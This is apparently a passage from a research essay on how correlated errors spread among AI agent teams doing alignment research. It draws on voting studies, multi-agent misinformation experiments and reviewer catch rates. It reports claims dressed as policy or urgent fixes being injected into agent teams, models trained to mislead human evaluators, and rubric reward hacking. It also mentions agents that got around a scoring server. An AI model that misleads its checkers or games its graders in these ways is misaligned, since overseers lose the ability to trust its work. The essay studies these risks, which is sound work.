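A natural remedy is to use models from different companies, but their errors can still be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

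All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items. They were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the items were ambiguous, so a model could reasonably depart from the majority answer. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, and on a separate test with fixed right answers it was equivalent to 1.99. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges.

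The correlation may be even higher in forecasting, one of the fields where checking is slow. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent models.

Combining models can do worse than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who did not already know the answer could not tell which model to believe. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

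An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that every model got wrong. That is only 3.3%, but far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. No vote among those models could have produced the right answers.

Teams of alignment agents usually consist of copies of one model, so correlations between copies matter most here. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They assumed that each yes-or-no vote reflects a hidden score and estimated the correlation between these scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors. The score correlation was about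 0.6 between models from different families. It averaged 0.84 between repeated votes by the same model, with a median of 1.00.

Li and Hai also derived the error rate that remains when the number of voters grows without limit. If each voter is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, an unlimited panel with ρ = 0.6 would still be wrong about 14% of the time. With ρ = 0.84, it would be wrong about 18% of the time, so an endless supply of copies would remove only about a tenth of the errors.

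Majority voting over repeated attempts can also make a model less accurate. If a model has a 60% chance of misjudging a step of a proof, the majority of nine independent attempts will be wrong 73% of the time. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that when models checked altered mathematical solutions, voting lowered the score of GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, from 76% to 32% on one measure.

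In a mathematics competition for AI systems, one entrant tried to make copies of a model differ by prompting some to start with small cases and others to work backwards. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that this did not solve the problem, and that using a more capable model mattered much more.

Copies can behave alike even when they have almost unlimited freedom. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents were free to create anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

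These choices are all fine, but copies could just as easily settle on a questionable one, such as a bad way to count refusals in an honesty test. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all be Claude models. A team of agents working on one research project resembles the experiment more than it resembles ordinary use.

### From one agent's note to a consensus

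Agents that work together read each other's notes. Suppose five agents are studying whether a training method makes a model more honest. One reads 20 of 3,000 transcripts and writes in the team's shared memory that the model does not recognise when it is being tested. This is false, since the model does recognise it in many of the transcripts the agent did not read.

The second agent reads the note and decides not to build more realistic tests. Its plan never mentions the claim. The third writes in a weekly summary that the model does not recognise the tests, and cites both the note and the plan. The fourth searches the shared memory before designing an experiment and finds three documents that seem to agree. The fifth writes in the safety report that several lines of work support the claim, although they all rest on the same 20 transcripts.

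*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an *atomic falsehood* as the smallest statement that is wrong by the standards of the task. It can be a factuality error, which contradicts a known answer, or a faithfulness error, which contradicts or goes beyond the agent's evidence. The first agent's note is both. Nobody on the team could have looked up the right answer, but anyone could have noticed that 20 transcripts do not support a claim about 3,000.

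An agent *adopts* the false claim if its output implies the claim or relies on it. An output relies on the claim if the agent's conclusion or action would not make sense without it. The second agent's plan relies on the claim in this way, so that agent has adopted it. The plan never states the claim, so a search for the false sentence would miss this adoption.

Xie and colleagues then measure the share of agents that have adopted the claim at each step. In the example, this share grows from 20% to 100%. The group reaches *false consensus* when the share passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds.

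In error reinforcement, a claim gains credibility because other agents repeat it or build on it. In the extreme case, collective confabulation, a group treats a claim as established when none of its members has any evidence for it. A true claim can spread in the same way, so the share of agents that accept a claim does not show whether it is true, and someone has to check the transcripts to find out.

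### When a claim spreads and when it dies out

To model this, Xie and colleagues borrow from the mathematics of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent i accepts the claim in round t. In the next round it is

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, and β is the chance that it picks the claim up from one agent that accepts it. If β is 0.3 and an agent reads messages from three others that accept the claim, it has a 66% chance of adopting it in that round.

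A claim that few agents accept will tend to spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta,$$

where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If everyone reads everyone else's messages, it equals the number of other agents. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In a group of three, the left side is 0.2 and the claim tends to die out. In a group of five, it is 0.4 and the claim tends to spread, although no agent has become more gullible.

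The condition works less well for teams that pass work down a line. If no later agent reports back to an earlier one, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition is never met. Yet a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last, as it did in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Their condition describes growth through feedback, and they present it as a rough guide to risk.

In the model, each message also has an independent chance of persuading the reader. This is doubtful for copies of one AI model, which tend to find the same claims plausible. Shared blind spots probably also make correction less likely, because a reviewer with the author's misconception has no reason to object. If so, the two problems make each other worse, because agents will readily accept from a colleague a mistake that many of them would make on their own.

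### What happened to planted errors

Xie and colleagues tested six popular systems for running teams of agents, with three or four agents in each. They planted a false notice in one agent's instructions, saying that a data source had moved. In five of the systems, every agent ended up using the notice. In the sixth, an average of 89% did. Some of the teams had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but that didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading.

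The result is less surprising than it looks. The notice was plausible and, unlike an ordinary mistake, it had the authority of an instruction, which agents usually have good reason to follow.

How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In two systems, a manager handed out work and collected the results. An error that Xie and colleagues planted with the manager reached every agent, but when they planted it with a worker, it reached 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other. In a research team, the agent that writes the weekly summary may be in a similar position to the manager, since everyone reads the summary.

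They also inserted false claims into the agents' messages while the teams worked on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks with known answers. Plainly stated claims reached the final product in 0–12% of runs, except in one system's work on mathematics, where the figure was 47%. When the claims were presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, they reached the final product in 77–100% of runs in five of the six systems.

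Those versions were deliberate attacks, but the difference matters for honest mistakes too. The false content was meant to be the same in each version, so the framing made agents far more willing to use it. An agent that writes up a weak result as settled may accidentally have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues tried asking each agent to review its own messages in three systems, but this hardly helped against the disguised claims, and at most 19% of final products were free of the error. A separate program that split messages into individual claims and checked them did much better, but it relied partly on a prepared knowledge base, which nobody has for an open research question.

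Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They found that stepping in at the second step left 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, while stepping in at the sixth left 3.9. We would expect more contaminated work to accumulate during a longer wait, and the measurement doesn't show whether the agents resisted the correction. But correcting a false claim later clearly means redoing more work that depends on it.

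### Whether discussion makes ordinary mistakes grow

Experiments with planted errors show that agents can spread a false claim, but not how often they amplify their own mistakes. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had groups of six agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The agents ran on three models from different companies. The questions came from two public collections with known answers, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

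Jamshidi divided the rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first, so a ratio above 1 means errors grew. With no interference, the ratio was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, so discussion did not make the agents' ordinary errors grow. When one agent inserted false claims from the start, the ratio was 1.28. It was highest, at 1.45, when Jamshidi corrupted the verifier, the part of the system meant to check claims.

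When one agent inserted false claims, the rate at which the other agents adopted them fell from 18% in the first round to 15% in the second. With a corrupted verifier, the rate rose from 17% to 18%. These changes are small, and the paper's tables do not always agree with each other, so the results are weak evidence on their own. But it makes sense that agents would have trouble recovering when the check they rely on supports the error.

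The way the agents were connected also affected how much errors grew under attack. Errors grew by a factor of 1.18 when the agents were arranged in a ring and received messages only from their neighbours, by 1.37 when every agent received messages from every other agent, and by 1.45 in a network with a few highly connected agents.

Even without defences, the groups answered 81.2% of questions correctly, compared with 79.1% for a single agent, but they used six times as much text. Of the defences used alone, checking claims against an outside source helped the most, raising accuracy to 84.4%. This is encouraging for factual questions, but an agent studying whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use has no outside source to check.

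### One source that lies

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments tested how agents decide whom to believe. In one, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It couldn't see the routes itself, but four scouts sent it reports. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could work out which scout was lying. If one scout repeatedly said a road was clear and two others said it was blocked, the agent could start to ignore the first. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that accepted every report and with another that excluded the liar as soon as two scouts contradicted it.

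As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that excluded the liar.

The scout was dishonest, but an agent would need the same method to spot a colleague that was honestly and repeatedly wrong. The method needs overlapping evidence. It would fail if all four scouts had the same blind spot, because no report would contradict another. It would also fail in the earlier example of the 20 transcripts, because only one agent had read any of them.

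### Groups whose shared facts favour the wrong option

A group can also reach a false conclusion when nobody has said anything false. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. They all know three points in Ann's favor and one in Ben's. Each agent also knows one more point in Ben's favor that the others don't. Each therefore knows three points for Ann and two for Ben, so all four prefer Ann. Together they know five points for Ben, so he is the better choice if the points are equally important.

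Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often get it wrong because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents such problems about hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed each case and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 cases for each model and also gave all the facts to a single agent for comparison.

The single agents chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36% of the time. The weaker groups did worse than chance (50%) because the facts they shared favoured the wrong option, and they usually failed to overcome this through discussion.

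The models could weigh the evidence, since single agents did it nearly perfectly. The groups failed because agents either did not mention the facts that only they knew or stopped arguing for them once the others seemed to agree. This could easily happen in research. Four agents might run different tests of a model, each find one small sign of dishonesty, and each leave it out of the discussion because the results they all share look good.

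Giving one agent all the facts solves the problem in the experiment, but a large research programme may produce more evidence than one agent can read. Somebody then has to decide what to include in a summary, and an odd result that only one agent has seen is easy to leave out.

Making agents more sceptical would not solve the problem either. An agent can err by believing a single unreliable scout or by ignoring the single colleague who has the decisive fact, and Anthropic argues that simply raising or lowering trust would fix one failure and worsen the other. Human institutions make trust conditional. A court, for example, discounts testimony from people with something to gain but still protects a lone witness. According to Anthropic, all the models it tested understand in the abstract that "consensus is not necessarily evidence", but they do not reliably act on it unprompted.

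Still, Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so the two skills can improve together. Its lead in the group decisions is so large that results from older models may be a poor guide to the agents companies will use next year. But even Mythos 5 groups got about 15% of cases wrong, where a single well-informed agent would almost always have been right.

### Where working together helped

Shared work can also produce good results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents posted on a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With the model Mythos Preview, this team found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21.

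Much of the difference can be explained by how the two groups worked. The team processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its findings came from parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the amount of text processed. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so using them together found more than either did alone.

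The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. They did not depend on each other's conclusions, so a flaw missed by one agent did not affect the others' work. Research that builds each step on the previous one lacks this protection. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes a similar distinction between software engineering, where errors are found quickly, and long-term planning, where there is no right answer to compare a plan with and an early error affects every later step.

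## Do undetected errors gather where checking is weakest?

People usually find a mistake in software soon after somebody runs it, but a mistake in a long-term plan can go unnoticed for years. If a research programme gives agents both sorts of work, most of its undetected errors might end up in the work that nobody can test. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Agents make mistakes in checkable work and in fuzzy work.
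2. Checks catch a smaller share of the mistakes in fuzzy work.
3. Agents build new work on claims that have passed the checks.
4. When new work rests on an undetected mistake, the checks often miss the mistake again.

Few would dispute that agents make mistakes in both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work, or that they build on accepted work. The open questions are how much the catch rates differ between the two, and how often one missed mistake leads to more.

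### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a research programme produces 1,000 checkable claims and 1,000 fuzzy claims, and 20% of each are wrong. The numbers in this example are invented. Checks catch 95% of the 200 wrong checkable claims and 40% of the 200 wrong fuzzy claims. That leaves 10 undetected errors in the checkable work and 120 in the fuzzy work. If the checks never reject a correct claim, about 1% of the accepted checkable claims are wrong, compared with 13% of the accepted fuzzy claims.

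Suppose agents use each accepted claim in three new claims, any new claim that rests on an error is also wrong, and the checks catch these new errors at the same rates as before. An undetected error in checkable work then leads directly to 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 new undetected errors on average, while one in fuzzy work leads to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

| Round | New undetected errors in checkable work | New undetected errors in fuzzy work |
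|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 120 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 216 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 389 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 700 |
| Total | about 12 | about 1,425 |

More generally, if agents use each claim k times and the checks catch a share c of errors, each undetected error has k(1 − c) undetected successors. Errors die out if this number is below 1:

$$k(1-c)<1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c>1-\frac1k .$$

The checks must catch more than two thirds of errors if agents use each claim three times, more than 90% if they use it ten times, and more than 95% if they use it 20 times. So even the checks on the checkable work in this example would catch too few errors if agents used each claim more than 20 times.

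The growth in the last column depends on strong assumptions, including that every new claim that cites an error inherits it. But a claim can be correct even if something it cites is wrong. If only half of the new claims inherit the error, each undetected fuzzy error has 0.9 successors instead of 1.8, and fuzzy errors die out too. The starting difference of 120 to 10 doesn't depend on how many claims inherit the error.

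In the model, each check also has an independent chance of catching the error. Suppose instead that the tests always catch 190 of the 200 checkable errors and never catch the other 10, perhaps because whoever wrote the tests had the same misconception as the agents. The catch rate is still 95%, but each of the 10 survivors now leads to three undetected errors, each of those leads to three more, and the third round adds 270 new errors. Preventing this takes both a high average catch rate and later checks that differ from the ones the error has already passed.

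However, using a claim can expose a mistake in it. If each use has a 30% chance of doing so, about a third of mistakes stay hidden after three uses, compared with 86% if the chance is 5%. A faulty function often makes a later program crash, and the programmer can then fix everything that depended on it. Bowkis and colleagues call this correction through iteration, and they think it works well in physics and less well in psychology. They don't expect alignment research to be able to rely on it, because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

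### What reviewers catch

A catch rate of 40% may be too high for one human reader. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reviews evidence from controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a similar result from medicine, where physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages.

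AI reviewers can do better on this sort of test. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system's 71% catch rate is just above the threshold for claims that agents use three times.

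All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made them good at detecting omissions in a single note. This is serious for alignment research because an agent can mislead readers just by leaving out the one test on which the model behaved badly.

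Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI review systems on contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and on real mistakes, and every system did worse on the real mistakes. Experimenters can also plant only errors that they recognise as errors. For example, they can't plant a wrong answer about whether honesty in tests predicts honesty in use, because nobody knows the right answer.

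Some studies compare different kinds of error under similar conditions. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In another, automated checkers with access to execution logs caught nearly all the planted failures to run an experiment properly, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. Both results support the claim that checks catch fewer errors in fuzzier work.

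How much reviewers catch also depends on what they can see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-run research in which auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50%. With records of how the work was done, they were right 81.5% of the time. Some research may look uncheckable mainly because the reviewer has only the write-up.

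For checkable work, 95% is realistic only if the check is good. A proof checker does better than that against false proofs, but agents that check their own work do much worse. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents tried to verify their solutions more than 99% of the time, and the errors their checks reported were usually real. But many wrong solutions also passed, so a pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct. Even when agents correctly detected an error, they repaired it only about half the time.

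### Training that rewards looking right

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. They point to training that rewards work for looking right, mistakes of an unfamiliar kind, the volume of work, and arguments that people can't follow. (They also expect AI research to be more correlated, which matters most when somebody combines many findings into one verdict.)

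The best evidence concerns training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win human approval, using automatic rewards that imitated human judgement. They then asked people whether the models' answers were right. On a reading task, people had three minutes to check an answer against a long passage. On a programming task, they had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The last two columns of the table apply an invented figure of three uses per claim to these results.

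| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Successors per undetected error before | Successors per undetected error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Programming | 30% | 48% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

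The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more persuasive, with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Evaluators spent about as much time on the trained model's answers as on the original model's, so laziness does not explain why they were misled. A model rewarded for actually being correct misled people much less often.

These were 2024 models with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were students and freelancers working under time limits. An expert with a full day would accept fewer wrong answers. But the programming result makes it hard to divide work neatly into checkable and fuzzy, because the task was checkable and the check used in training was still weak. The model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests. It learned to write tangled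 programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still wrong.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the strength of the check while keeping the task the same. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with an AI grader that marked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

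With a weak grader, the share of wrong new credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The panel is not ground truth, but this is good evidence that a weak check lets errors through and that training against it makes the problem worse. The fixed 40% in the worked example may therefore be too optimistic for agents rewarded in training for passing the same sort of review.

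The problem remained even with the strong grader. Judges with the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less relevant, and the list mostly rewarded completeness.

But models don't learn to exploit every weakness in a grader during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. Models took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task.

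### Unfamiliar mistakes

Reviewers experienced in human research know where people tend to make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents will make mistakes where no reviewer would look. For example, models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might detect that it is being tested from clues in an agent-written test that a person would miss.

People and models do seem to make different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four models could detect AI-generated images offered as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them. Correlations between people and each model were only 0.26 to 0.34.

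But this is partly good news for human review. If an agent and its reviewer are each wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer will miss 80% of the agent's errors when their errors have a correlation of 0.75, but only 44% when the correlation is 0.3. On these numbers, a person (0.3) would be a much better check on an agent than another agent (0.75).

Unfamiliarity therefore seems to be the weakest of the four reasons. It could still matter a great deal in alignment research if people can't see the unfamiliar mistakes even when they look, but judging images is too different from judging research to settle this.

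### More work than people can read

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents broad research topics and told them to keep making progress, using subscriptions costing $800 a month. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes. One person spending three working days on each would need more than seven months to review them all. Another system, ScientistTwo, generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read only 33 of them.

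If people read 38% of the papers, as they did there, and catch 40% of the errors in what they read, they catch about 15% of all errors. Each undetected error that agents use three times would then have about 2.5 undetected successors.

Reviewers also seem to read less carefully when there is more to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public code for AI research and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, on both AI-written and other changes. AI-written changes were less likely to get any review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it may come from a few very busy contributors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that the volume of AI-written code, and authors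 who took little responsibility for it, tired reviewers and led to shallow or missed reviews.

It is less clear that this lets more errors through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers were busier in general, with no noticeable shift toward fixing bugs. The comparison is crude and would miss bugs that nobody found within two weeks. Still, it is evidence that more AI work and less review don't necessarily mean more errors, at least for code, where tests and users can catch what reviewers miss.

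People may also trust AI work too readily, especially when checking it is tiresome. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If so, an agent's explanation would help reviewers most with work that was already easy to check.

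Over-reliance on AI varies a lot between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time on easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Alignment researchers may be more careful than either group, but few of them would be working on easy tasks.

### Arguments people cannot follow

Bowkis and colleagues think that research on aligning very capable systems may use concepts people don't have, or patterns an agent has learned from more data than anyone could read. This is a prediction about future agents, so there is little to measure yet. The Lean community certified the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was far too long for people to review, but the community had a proof checker and an agreed statement of the theorem.

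Without a proof checker, reviewers could refuse to accept any argument they can't follow. This would keep out the errors in those arguments, but the developer would also lose any that were correct, and a competitor with lower standards might use them. The danger comes from accepting arguments that reviewers can't follow because the agents have been right about everything people could check.

### Hidden errors in checkable work

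An objection to the whole argument is that scores invite gaming, so checkable work has plenty of hidden errors of its own. The agents that found ways around the scoring server in the weak-to-strong study are one example. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another, without any sign of gaming. Their agents wrote a program to certify lower bounds in optimisation problems, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit by other agents found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. When the agents repaired it and checked the old records again, only 188 bounds were still certified. (They did not find that any of the bounds was false, only that the justification for some of them was invalid.)

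Here one mistake in a checker affected 81 results. In the worked example, an error that agents use 269 times will spread unless later checks catch more than 99.6% of the errors it leads to. Hidden errors in checkable work may be rare, but one error can do the most damage in the most widely used tools and benchmarks. Trust makes this worse, because people have little reason to recheck results that a program has certified.

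Such errors are also easier to recover from. The agents in the story could fix the program and rerun every record, and they then knew which results to withdraw. If 269 conclusions had rested on a mistaken view of what counts as deception, someone would have had to reconsider each one, and reviewers might have disagreed about which to withdraw.

So the objection doesn't reverse the argument, but it changes where people should look for undetected errors. The danger is greatest where the check in use is weak compared with the pressure to pass it. This is usually true of fuzzy work, and it is also true of a benchmark that agents have spent a week trying to beat.

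### How often agents reuse fuzzy claims

In the worked example, agents use fuzzy claims as often as checkable ones, but in practice they may well use them less. A programmer can import a function in one line, while a paragraph about honesty may never be used again. At a catch rate of 40%, undetected errors die out if agents use each claim fewer than about 1.7 times on average.

Averages may be misleading here, because a few fuzzy claims affect almost everything. Suppose agents use one of 100 fuzzy claims 100 times and never use the other 99, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors that come from using a wrong claim. The average claim is used once, so each error would lead to 0.6 new ones on average, and errors should die out. But if the widely used claim is wrong, 60 new errors will remain after review. A definition of deception, or the assumption that a model can't tell when it is being tested,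 could easily be this widely used, and agents may rely on it without citing it.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of agents that design their own measures of alignment. If a measure has a flaw that people can't see, all later research that tries to improve the score inherits the flaw. Each later result can still pass a sound test of whether the score went up. The original mistake is in fuzzy work, but most of the errors that follow from it would be in work that counts as checkable.

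People might also rely less on fuzzy AI research because they know some of it is wrong. If a company treats a thousand AI-written papers as cautiously as ten human ones, it avoids much of the false confidence but also loses much of the benefit of automation. This seems likely while people make the decisions. Their caution is less likely to protect a programme in which agents choose what to build on, unless the agents are equally cautious.

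### Compared with human research

Human researchers share errors too, and alignment research done only by people would contain many. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large projects that replicated 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false, but these figures make it hard to treat human research as an error-free standard.

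Many of the errors in human research are also in work that people could have checked. In 2018, researchers tried to reproduce the computational results of 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and estimated that they could do so for only 26%. They often failed because they couldn't obtain the data and code. Rerunning a calculation is fairly well-defined when the materials are available, but it takes a person days or weeks, and journals rarely ask for it. Errors can therefore gather in work that nobody has bothered to check, as well as in work that nobody can check.

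AI agents could quickly increase how much published research gets checked. One agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. If agents did this routinely, research would contain fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be in work that nobody can rerun. That would fit the argument that undetected errors gather where checking is weakest.

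### Whether agents judge better than people

Agents may also become better reviewers than the people who now check them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

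These models were from late 2025, so today's are probably better. Gusev and Bernal Neira also report that agents found and corrected every known error in their agents' work before any person looked at it. People didn't independently review the same material, so this doesn't show that they would have missed those errors, but it is a reason not to assume that human review is always the stronger check.

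The weakness is again that agents resemble each other. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human pairs. A panel of agents may therefore catch more errors on average than any one person and still miss the same ones every time. In the worked example, such a panel could raise the catch rate from 40% to 70% and cut the average number of successors per error from 1.8 to 0.9. But if the remaining 30% of errors are ones that no agent can detect, each of those still has three successors.

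The scientists' ratings were also opinions about criticisms, and judging whether a physics paper has a flaw is easier than judging what an experiment implies about a future AI system. In TASTE, models did little better than chance at predicting researchers' preferences between safety proposals. Agents will probably become better than people at finding errors in research papers, but it is much less certain that this will happen soon for the most conceptual parts of alignment research.

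### An experiment that could test the argument

Most of the evidence so far comes from separate studies of code, peer review and model training, which differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) come closest to making the comparison within a single study, in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They had teams of three agents answer questions about facts, common sense and moral judgement, and gave some of the agents a false passage. They then compared each team's discussion with a simple majority vote among agents that had seen the same passages but could not talk to each other.

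When two or three of the three agents had read the false passage, discussion often helped. When only one had read it, discussion was never significantly better than the vote. On moral judgement, discussion was then worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the team decided by voting. This fits the idea that false claims do more damage where agents can't settle a question by reasoning from facts. But the false passages were also especially persuasive on the moral questions, which may explain the result equally well.

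The moral questions also had an answer key, and the agents had no test they could run on any task, so the experiment compared subject areas rather than methods of checking. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) is larger, with 540 invented claims in eight fields and at four levels of plausibility. Controlling plausibility this way would help, but a false claim about mathematics is not necessarily easier for an agent to check than one about art.

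No study seems to have directly compared checkable and uncheckable work. A better experiment would use the same claims in both conditions and change only the check. Researchers could take 100 claims from alignment projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the researchers know how each claim turned out but the agents don't. (Bowkis and colleagues suggest using such projects as a source of known answers.) They would make 20 of the claims false, then give all 100 to 40 teams of agents as the starting point for a longer project.

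Half of the teams could rerun the experiments behind the claims. The other half would have only the written reports and each other's opinions. Over five rounds, the researchers would record how many false claims each team caught, how often agents used the ones it missed, and how many of the new claims inherited the mistake. They could then calculate the number of undetected successors per error in each condition. If the argument is right, this number should be clearly higher for the teams that can't rerun anything. If both numbers were below 1, errors would still be more common in the uncheckable work, but they would not multiply.

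The researchers could also give another group of teams a score that is easy to game, to test whether a bad check is worse than none. They should count the agents' own mistakes too, since planted ones are probably easier to catch. They would need to compare whole teams, because 50 errors in one team may all come from the same early misunderstanding.

The main limitation is that the researchers must know the answers. They could include the claim that a training method would work on a larger model, if somebody has since tried it, but not the claim that a model which behaves well when little is at stake will also behave well when it could escape human control.

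## Combining many findings into one safety verdict

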